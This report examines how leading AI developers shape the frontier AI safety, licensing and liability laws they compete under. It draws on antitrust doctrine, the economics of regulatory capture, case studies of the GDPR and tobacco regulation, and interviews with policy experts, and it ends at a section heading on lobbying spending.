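# How leading AI companies shape the compute, licensing and liability rules they compete under

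## The rules in question and the right to lobby for them

Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed laws aimed at the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the US Congress is debating one of its own. Such laws determine which companies are regulated, what a company must do before it releases a model, and who pays when a model causes harm. The regulated companies take part in writing these laws by testifying before committees, commenting on drafts, paying trade associations to argue on their behalf, and negotiating with governors and legislators. Because these companies also compete with one another, a duty that costs one much more than another will shift business between them, whether or not its drafters intended that.

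This report centres on frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms that a draft federal bill of June 2026 would bind. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. Meta, which owns Facebook, also trains models. Representative Scott Franklin, who co-sponsored a narrower bill that grew out of the draft, spoke of a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An incumbent is a company already in this group, and an entrant is one trying to join it.

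### The vocabulary of the rules

A legislature that wants to regulate only the most capable models needs a way to identify them, ideally before anyone has tested them. Most have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legal duties apply above a set amount, called a compute threshold. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer" under the Act, but the heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A start-up with a huge computing budget and few customers is therefore exempt from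 much of the law until its revenue passes that mark.

Under licensing, a company needs official permission before it trains, releases or exports something. The US Commerce Department, for instance, decides which Chinese companies may buy advanced American chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 of these chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. Registration is a weaker requirement, though the two can look alike on paper. A clause in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and a required payment. A company that has not filed is breaking the law, but the clause does not require an official to judge whether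 the model is safe enough to go ahead.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, liability rules determine whether the hospital can recover its losses, and from whom. Two bills in Congress would let victims of such hacking sue the agents' developers and operators, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Under American copyright law, for example, a website that hosts its users' uploads can avoid paying damages for pirated copies if, among other things, it removes them promptly once the owner complains. New York's RAISE Act gives frontier developers no safe harbour. Its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section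 1424*, 2026), so a developer that fully complies with the Act can still face a lawsuit.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. A federal AI statute might, for example, bar states from requiring their own safety audits. Under "floor" preemption, federal law overrides only weaker state laws, so a state could keep a stricter audit requirement.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from those of the public. A standard American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved the existing trunk airlines' fares and admitted no new trunk airline between 1938 and 1978. A race model is a mathematical model of developers who choose between speed and safety while competing to be first. In a very simple one, two companies each decide how long to test their systems. The company that tests less is more likely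 to finish first, and the less the winner has tested, the higher the chance of a disaster.

### Six regimes in December 2026

The main regimes are at different stages. One is a bill, and another is an instruction to federal agencies that places no duty on developers.

| Regime | Status | Who is covered | Chief duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025; European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; more duties for models with "systemic risk" | Document the model; where there is systemic risk, assess and reduce it |
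| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
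| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus independent audits |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (federal) | Bill introduced July 23, 2026; not passed; sponsor reworking it | Frontier developers, in three tiers by size | Report on models; larger firms also publish a framework and undergo audits |
| Executive Order 14365 (federal) | Signed December 11, 2025 | Federal agencies, and through them the states | Challenge state AI laws; withhold some broadband money |

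The European rules have the widest reach because they apply to any company that places a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The American developers must therefore comply with EU rules as well as those of California and New York. Providers whose models were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

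The three state laws are similar. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that New York's amended act closely tracks California's in many respects, and both center on a frontier AI framework. New York requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish this framework, a document on how it handles catastrophic risks (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). The statute lists the subjects to cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous and the measures that then apply, but the developer sets the thresholds and chooses the measures. Each developer therefore writes much of the rule that binds it, even without any lobbying.

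The state laws differ in ways that cost companies money and staff time. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they determine that one has happened or learn facts that make it reasonable to think so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports these duties, along with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

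New York's act also changed after it was signed. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 on condition that lawmakers amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, dates the amendment to March 27, 2026. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole article that the first version had added to state law and replaces it with a new one. Anyone who wanted a different rule therefore had nine months after the legislature's vote to ask for it.

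The FRONTIER Act is going through a similar rewrite. As introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, it would put more requirements on larger developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Large developers would also need a framework and a yearly audit, and very large ones would also retain a federally licensed verifier to assess their risk controls continuously. If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could issue a stop order suspending the development, release or use of a particular model.

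*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and on November 19 Trahan released an outline that would turn the bill's preemption clause into a federal minimum that states could exceed. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) found that the full text was still not available. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, according to press reports summarised by Lau and colleagues. If Congress does not pass H.R. 9925 before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it under a new number. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026)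 reported that, as of December 4, lawmakers had not agreed even on whether federal law should override state law.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 works indirectly, because a president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Its stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and California's law stayed in force. The table excludes the accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker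 Nvidia signed with Trump in September 2026, because it is voluntary.

### Why antitrust law leaves lobbying alone

In the United States, competition law mostly does not restrict lobbying for a rule that rivals cannot afford to follow. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolisation and agreements that restrain trade, so five developers who agreed among themselves to keep a sixth out of the market would risk prosecution. But if they agreed to ask Congress for a law that kept the sixth out, they would generally be immune from antitrust liability under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court decisions.

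*Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) arose from a fight between railroads and truckers over long-distance freight. Twenty-four railroads, an association of their presidents and a public relations firm campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking, and they presented much of their material as the work of independent citizens' groups. They also persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks on the state's roads. Forty-one trucking companies and their trade association sued. The trial judge found that the railroads had set out to destroy the truckers as competitors. The Supreme Court largely accepted that finding but ruled unanimously for the railroads.

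Justice Hugo Black saw no sign that Congress had intended a statute about business to regulate politics, and he reasoned that representative government depends on people telling officials what they want. Reading the statute otherwise would also have raised a problem under the First Amendment, which protects the right to petition the government. The petitioners' motives therefore made no difference. People commonly ask for laws because they hope to gain from them, and officials would lose a valuable source of information if only people with nothing to gain could speak.

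*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) is the closer parallel to AI regulation, because the disputed rule raised costs for a whole industry and small firms could bear them less easily. The trustees of the miners' union's welfare fund sued a small coal company for unpaid contributions. The company replied that the union and the large coal operators had conspired to drive small operators out of business. It alleged that, among other steps, they had together persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for firms selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, and had then urged the Authority to cut back purchases that were largely exempt from the wage rule. The trial judge told the jury that these approaches could be illegal if their purpose was to eliminate the small companies. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a joint effort to influence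 public officials does not violate the antitrust laws, even if it is intended to eliminate competition. The ruling protected only the appeals to government, so a private agreement between the union and the large operators to impose the same wages on other companies could still break the law.

The main exception is for shams. In *Noerr*, Black had allowed that a campaign ostensibly aimed at government might be a cover for direct interference with a competitor's business. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), a group of trucking companies allegedly opposed their rivals' applications for operating permits almost automatically, with or without grounds, so that the proceedings themselves would keep the rivals out. The Court let the suit against them go ahead. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), it set a demanding test for treating a lawsuit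 as a sham. The lawsuit must first be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could expect to win. If it is, the court then asks whether the company was using the process, rather than its outcome, to hurt a competitor.

That distinction between process and outcome keeps the exception narrow. In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), a company with more than 95 per cent of the billboard market in Columbia, South Carolina, had close ties to city officials. After a competitor arrived, the city restricted new billboards, which hurt the newcomer far more than the incumbent, whose signs were already standing. The Supreme Court held that the incumbent's lobbying was not a sham, because the company sincerely wanted the ordinance. A frontier developer that sincerely wants a costly licensing law because entrants could not comply would be in the same position.

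Private rule-making gets less protection. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private standards association with new members to vote down plastic conduit. They had no antitrust immunity, although many states and cities routinely adopted the association's code as law. AI developers that write technical standards in private bodies therefore run an antitrust risk that they do not run when they lobby a legislature.

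Ordinary AI lobbying is well within what the doctrine protects. In May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, which he signed anyway. The railroads had made the same kind of request to Pennsylvania's governor. The doctrine protects small developers, safety campaigners and trade unions on the same terms, without endorsing what any of them ask for. Black's Court decided that antitrust judges should not police politics, but did not decide whether the resulting laws would be good.

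American antitrust law largely settles whether developers may seek favourable rules, but two other questions remain. Do frontier developers shape the rules on compute, licensing and liability to their own advantage? And are race models flawed because they assume those rules are fixed, when the racers can help to change them?

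## How a safety rule changes competition between developers

A rule that costs a company money can still raise the company's profits if it hurts competitors badly enough. Economists worked out how in the 1970s and 1980s by studying the trucking, oil and coal industries. Their work underlies most accusations that AI developers want regulation for selfish reasons.

### Why an industry would want regulation

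In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He rejected the assumption that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Companies cannot compel people to do things as governments can, so an industry might use the state's power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products (butter producers wanted the state to suppress margarine) or fix prices.

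Stigler thought control over entry was usually worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. By Stigler's figures, the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and that regulation will often also slow the growth of new firms.

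Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railroads most on short journeys, so he expected tighter limits in states where the average rail haul was short, and he found them. Texas and Louisiana set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Railroads were evidently not the only influence, since limits were also looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. Rail haul length, truck ownership among farmers and road quality together explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

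Stigler's most famous sentence is therefore too strong, and a critique in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists it first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. Large drug companies can more easily afford the trials American regulators require than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell. The milder version is more useful for AI, because a safety law could prevent accidents and entrench incumbents at the same time, so evidence for one effect is not evidence against the other.

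### Raising rivals' costs

A dominant company can weaken a competitor by making its business more expensive to run, a method Salop and Scheffman described in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). This is cheaper than the textbook method of selling at a loss until the competitor gives up, because the larger company usually loses more money than its victim in a price war. The competitor does not have to close, because a company with higher costs soon produces less, and the dominant company can then charge more or sell more. Salop and Scheffman listed government regulation among the possible tools and observed that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing. They also cited the *Pennington* case, because higher wages cost small, labour-intensive mines more than large mechanised ones.

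Their model has one dominant company and a fringe of small ones that accept the market price. The dominant company sells whatever buyers want beyond what the fringe supplies:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here x is the dominant company's sales, D is total demand at price p, S is the fringe's supply, and a is the strength of the cost-raising measure. Suppose the measure adds m dollars to the fringe's cost of making one more unit. The fringe supplies less, so the dominant company can sell its old quantity at a higher price. If each extra dollar on the price leads the fringe to supply s more units and buyers to take d fewer, the price rises by:

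m × s / (s + d)

The dominant company gains if this rise exceeds the increase in its own average cost. Its total profit grows only if it gains more from its rivals' weakness than it spends on compliance.

Whether the dominant company gains from the rule depends heavily on how sensitive buyers are to price. In an invented example, the rule adds $10 a unit to the fringe's costs and $2 to the dominant company's. If s is 3 and d is 1, the price rises by $7.50 and the dominant company makes an extra $5.50 a unit. If buyers are much more sensitive to price, so that d is 27, the price rises by only $1 and the company loses $1 a unit. Salop and Scheffman also found that a measure that raises everyone's costs can increase the whole industry's profits, provided that newcomers cannot enter and buyers have few alternatives. Consumers normally lose from the higher price, but they may gain if the measure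 makes the product more attractive, as a safety rule would if it gave them good reason to trust AI systems they now avoid.

This model is hard to apply to AI laws mainly because it concerns costs that grow with output, while much of the cost of an AI safety law is fixed. A developer must write a safety framework and pay an auditor whether it has a million users or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost does not change the expense of serving one more customer, so a rival that stays in business has no direct reason to raise its prices or sell less. The incumbent gains if the cost drives a rival out, deters a new entrant, or uses up money that a rival short of cash would have spent on its product. The law's effect on competition therefore depends mainly on whether any competitor's finances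 are tight enough for the cost to change its plans.

### An invented example

Suppose a law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1 per cent of its revenue. A company with $100 million pays 20 per cent, which could easily exceed its profit. If the legislature exempts companies with revenue under $500 million, the smaller company no longer bears this cost, while the larger one still does.

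| Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% of revenue | Nothing |
| $499 million | 4% | Nothing |
| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption moves the burden onto the incumbents, who now pay $20 million each while the smallest companies pay nothing. It also means that a company's costs jump by $20 million when its revenue crosses the threshold. If profit before this expense is 10 per cent of revenue, a company with revenue of $499 million makes about $50 million. With $2 million more in revenue it would make about $30 million, and it would need almost $700 million in revenue to make $50 million again. A company near the threshold therefore has a reason to hold back its growth, or to sell itself to an incumbent that already pays. Stigler's second prediction, that regulation will slow the growth of new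 firms, can come true even when the rule exempts small companies.

Comparing a rule's cost with revenue can exaggerate the burden on a developer that has raised a lot of money but sold little. If the company with $100 million in revenue had also raised $2 billion to train a model, the $20 million would be 1 per cent of the money raised, and its investors would probably not abandon the project over it.

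### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that would profit from a rule still has to persuade politicians to pass it, and harm to its competitors is a poor public argument. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained in 1983 how such rules pass anyway. Yandle had joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators about costs. He found that many regulators already understood the costs, and that some companies feared he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules.

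Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory is named after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a public reason to act, and the bootleggers had money to offer. The two groups did not need to coordinate.

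Bootleggers and Baptists did not want exactly the same law. Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that a Baptist might also favour a ban on drinking on Sundays, which would ruin the bootlegger's trade. He therefore advised checking a rule's details for signs of commercial interest, such as stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, or a requirement to install a particular technology when a limit on pollution would have been enough. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States celebrated, as did most environmental groups. A comparable AI law might exempt models already on sale, or require a testing method that only one developer had built.

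Yandle's account of the northern spotted owl shows how a company can profit from a rule that also restricts it. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to protect the bird, at some cost to itself. The same protection closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, and lumber prices rose sharply. Weyerhaeuser, which had employed biologists to look for owls on other people's land, earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, up 81 per cent on a year earlier. One quarter's profits don't show how much of the increase came from the owl protections rather than from other influences on lumber prices, but the company had clearly not suffered from the rule overall.

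Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists fits too many cases, because almost every rule has sincere supporters and some company that profits from it. Yandle himself remarked that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere once one knows to look. The fact that a company profits from a rule does not show that it wanted the rule for the profit.

### Three reasons to ask for a rule

A developer that campaigns for a safety law may want to burden its rivals. It may also want the precaution for its own sake but be afraid to take it alone. For example, two developers might each prefer to test a model for six months before release, but expect to lose their customers if they wait while the other ships. A law requiring the tests would let both of them wait. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (large AI models that companies adapt to many uses), Vipra and Korinek (2023)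 warn that competition may push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research.

A third motive is to reduce the company's legal risk. The company might hope that a court will treat compliance as a defence, or that a mild law now will prevent a severe one later. R Street, a free-market think tank, lists fear of harsher rules among the reasons AI companies try to influence regulation.

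These motives lead to different requests.

| Motive | What the company would ask for | What it would oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Burden rivals | Fixed costs that reach small firms; easier terms for existing models; a required method it already uses | Exemptions for small firms; public help with compliance |
| Bind everyone to a precaution | The same duty for every company that could cause the harm, itself included; inspections and real penalties | Loopholes for any serious competitor |
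| Reduce legal risk | A safe harbour; one national standard; duties it already meets | New grounds for lawsuits; stricter state laws |

A request for broad coverage is weak evidence of a developer's motive, because a developer worried about catastrophe and one hoping to stop start-ups could both make it. Their response to an exemption for companies too small to cause the harm is better evidence, since the first has little reason to object and the second has a strong one. Views on enforcement help distinguish a company that needs its competitors to keep a promise, which will want inspectors, from one that needs a legal defence, which may be happy with paperwork. A company can also have more than one motive. Its researchers may want the precaution while its lawyers want the legal defence, and both will support the same bill, which makes it harder to infer motives from what developers have asked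 for.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets researchers directly compare competition before and after an expensive rule took effect. It restricts how companies collect and share personal data, and regulators could enforce it from May 25, 2018, with fines of up to 4 per cent of global revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside suppliers that websites use to sell advertisements, count visitors and host material. Their software opened the home pages of more than 27,000 popular sites as if from France and recorded which suppliers each page contacted. They did this 14 times between May and December 2018, starting just before enforcement began.

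The average site used 14.5 suppliers before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of 15 per cent. The *Management Science* version of *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) gives the same percentage. When a site had used Google's advertising platform alongside another advertising supplier and then dropped one of the two, it kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time.

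The researchers measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage share and runs from near zero to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose from 146 to 171, or 17 per cent, and by 25 per cent among advertising suppliers. Google and Facebook account for the increase; without them, the index fell by 6.2 per cent. Both companies lost customers, but their share grew because the market shrank. Google Analytics, for instance, went from 78 per cent of sites to 72 per cent.

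By the end of 2018 the overall concentration index had returned almost to where it started, although advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. It is hard to say how much of the recovery was due to weak enforcement, but regulators fined nobody in this industry over these practices until the end of 2020, and sites may have noticed. Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices, and they had no unaffected websites to use as a comparison, because foreign sites changed their behaviour too. They therefore trust their figures for the first week more than the later ones.

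The mechanism also differs from the one in the invented example. The researchers suggest that websites may have preferred large suppliers because those suppliers offered a better product or seemed legally safer. Concentration rose by about 25 points both on sites with a recognised consent tool and on sites without one, so pop-up requests for consent made little difference. If AI laws work in the same way, a hospital or bank might choose a famous developer because its own lawyers would worry less, even if a smaller competitor had complied just as carefully. Exempting the smaller company would not prevent this, and might make its customers more nervous.

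### Why Philip Morris wanted tobacco regulation

The GDPR study shows an effect on a market, not what Google or Facebook wanted. For tobacco, the evidence shows what a company wanted rather than the effect on the market, because lawsuits forced the companies to release their private papers. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States when it supported a law to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate them. The FDA had claimed that power in 1996, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2000. By then Philip Morris was preparing its own version of FDA regulation. It began an internal Regulatory Strategy Project in 1999 and drew up five principles for acceptable regulation the next year, according to *Is Philip Morris Driving the FDA Regulation Train?* by PR Watch, a site that campaigns against corporate public relations. The first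 was that adults must remain free to smoke.

McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, concluded from a keyword search of the released papers that the company changed its position as part of a broad effort to present itself as socially responsible. Philip Morris also ran polls that offered two extreme choices, so that the public would appear to agree with it, according to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005). McDaniel and Malone warned that FDA oversight might lead smokers to think cigarettes were becoming safer, and might eventually protect the company in court.

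In public, Philip Morris gave more ordinary reasons for supporting FDA regulation. It wanted national manufacturing standards and complained that counterfeit and smuggled cigarettes made competition unfair, as Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures* reported. But it opposed one bill that would have supplied such standards and let the FDA order changes to the manufacturing process, according to California Healthline's *Philip Morris Wants FDA Tobacco Regulation*. A lobbyist for the American Lung Association suspected that the company wanted rules "written to its liking".

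A version of the bill passed the House by 326 votes to 102 in July 2008, and President Obama signed the final law in June 2009. Products on sale by February 15, 2007 could stay on the market without prior review, while new ones needed the agency's clearance. This exemption is the kind of detail Yandle recommended looking for, and Philip Morris's main competitors opposed the bill, which critics nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law's fees fit his account less well. Manufacturers paid in proportion to their market share, so the largest company paid the most, and a flat cost of $20 million would have suited Philip Morris better.

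On the whole, the papers are stronger evidence of the third motive, legal and reputational protection, than of a plan to burden rivals, though the company had reason to want both results. The company's motives don't make the law bad for public health. Health organisations also campaigned for it because they wanted its advertising limits and stronger warnings, whatever Philip Morris stood to gain.

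### Whether AI developers have the same incentive

Vipra and Korinek argue that foundation-model companies may lobby for rules that strengthen existing barriers to entry, such as restrictions on computing power, or create new ones, such as safety standards. They reason that larger companies can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. They note that the heads of Google and OpenAI had called for more regulation, and that Google's chief executive had praised the GDPR as a template for AI. They do not claim to know what the two executives intended, and they ask regulators to independently weigh safety against market concentration.

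R Street goes further and compares AI safety campaigners to the Baptists who supported alcohol bans on moral grounds, and established developers to the bootleggers who profited from them. It accepts that many of the campaigners are sincere. It argues that strong competition makes established developers more tempted to seek rules that hold back rivals. The price of AI models, adjusted for quality, has fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023, and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with around ten more close behind.

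Those figures partly undermine the argument. The companies pushing prices down include some of the richest in the world, and a fixed compliance cost of $20 million would not drive Google or Meta out of the market. A law with costs of that size could protect an incumbent only by stopping smaller companies, and several AI laws exempt smaller companies from their heaviest duties. This is the strongest objection to applying the theory here. If start-ups pay nothing, a developer that supports the law is volunteering for a cost its future competitors escape. Vipra and Korinek wrote in September 2023, before the EU, California or New York had passed its law, so they could not account for the exemptions in those laws.

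Stigler's example of oil import quotas suggests that a rule can favour small firms without serving the public. The smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, and the largest received 3.8 per cent. Stigler thought this typical, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The industry as a whole still profited at the consumer's expense. The comparison with AI is limited, because the quotas gave every refiner something valuable, while an exemption from an AI law spares a small developer a cost that its larger competitors must pay.

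An exemption therefore removes most of the reason to use a law against the smallest companies. It leaves a weaker reason to use one against mid-sized companies, which pay 4 per cent of revenue in the example where the largest pays 0.1 per cent. The other two motives remain, because even when every start-up is exempt, a developer can still want its strongest competitors to test their models properly, or want a defence in court.

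## How developers influence rules, and when influence is capture

A developer that wants a rule still has to persuade officials to adopt it. It can brief a committee's staff, suggest wording for a bill, pay for research, hire former government employees, or help elect sympathetic legislators. These methods are legal and common, and companies use them for sensible proposals as well as selfish ones, so showing that a developer influenced a rule is only part of showing capture.

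### What policy experts observed

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024, about the methods the industry was using to influence policy in the United States. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four from European and British organisations. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

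The interviewer first asked each expert what AI regulation should achieve and which companies were trying to shape it. He then showed them a table of ways industries influence policy, drawn from research on capture, and asked which mattered most in AI and whether they would add others. Two of the researchers drew up a list of codes, the other two independently applied it to the anonymised transcripts, and the first two settled any disagreements. The researchers describe agreement between the coders as very high but give no statistic.

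| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings, dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping the research that officials rely on |
| Information management | 9 | Releasing helpful facts and withholding others |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to executives and engineers |
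| Media capture | 7 | Influencing journalists, or paying for coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations |

Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, the form of capture Stigler described, and two of them doubted it. One, a think-tank executive, said that developers had not yet made enough of a business from their products to want that kind of protection. That argument is less convincing now, because by June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The other, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. That is still a reason to doubt that a $20 million compliance bill would keep any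 company from developing frontier models.

Most interviewees did not think US policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues caution against reading their results that way. The counts show how many people mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any law. The table may also have prompted some answers. The sample was not random, and it included nobody from the developers to dispute what the others said. Interviews also date quickly. Only four experts named donations as an important channel, but eighteen months later the industry's backers began building some of the best-funded campaign groups in American politics.

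### Expertise, drafting, research money and jobs

Companies that supply expertise can set the agenda long before anyone drafts a bill. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised precautions as its models became more capable. Some experts worried that such documents, and the voluntary commitments companies had made at the White House that year, in effect set the agenda for regulation. California and New York now require large developers to publish and follow a similar document. Anthropic had given officials a worked example when they had few others, and the resulting legal duty was one it already largely met. Wei and colleagues note that such self-regulation can often be beneficial, and an untested rule written from scratch might well have been worse.

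Companies also propose wording for rules. Time magazine reported in June 2023, using documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. In a 2022 paper sent to officials, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as its GPT-3 model was not in itself "high-risk", a label that would have brought heavy duties. Time found that several amendments OpenAI proposed later appeared in the version the European Parliament approved. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked it to explain how it deployed its systems safely. Both accounts can be true, because a company asked how a draft would work in practice will usually suggest changes that favor it. OpenAI's success was also partial, since the final Act places separate duties on general-purpose models. Anthropic has since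 published its own draft bill.

Research money influences rules less directly. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent research on AI safety. The companies ran it through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had set up that summer to engage with governments on AI policy. The forum did not plan to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). A grant like this can have an effect without changing anyone's conclusions. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can make academics who already agree with them more prominent by supporting them. University researchers also depend on companies for the computing power to study large models, so they have reason to choose projects that a company would want to host.

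Staff moves between government and industry are easier to document. Cédric O, a former French official previously known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU AI Act. Two interviewees independently raised his case. Another recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer's top aide had taken a policy job at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The extra invitation was a small advantage and may have had other causes. One expert expected such hiring to grow once AI laws took effect, because companies would want the connections of the people who wrote the first rules.

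### What the companies spend on lobbying

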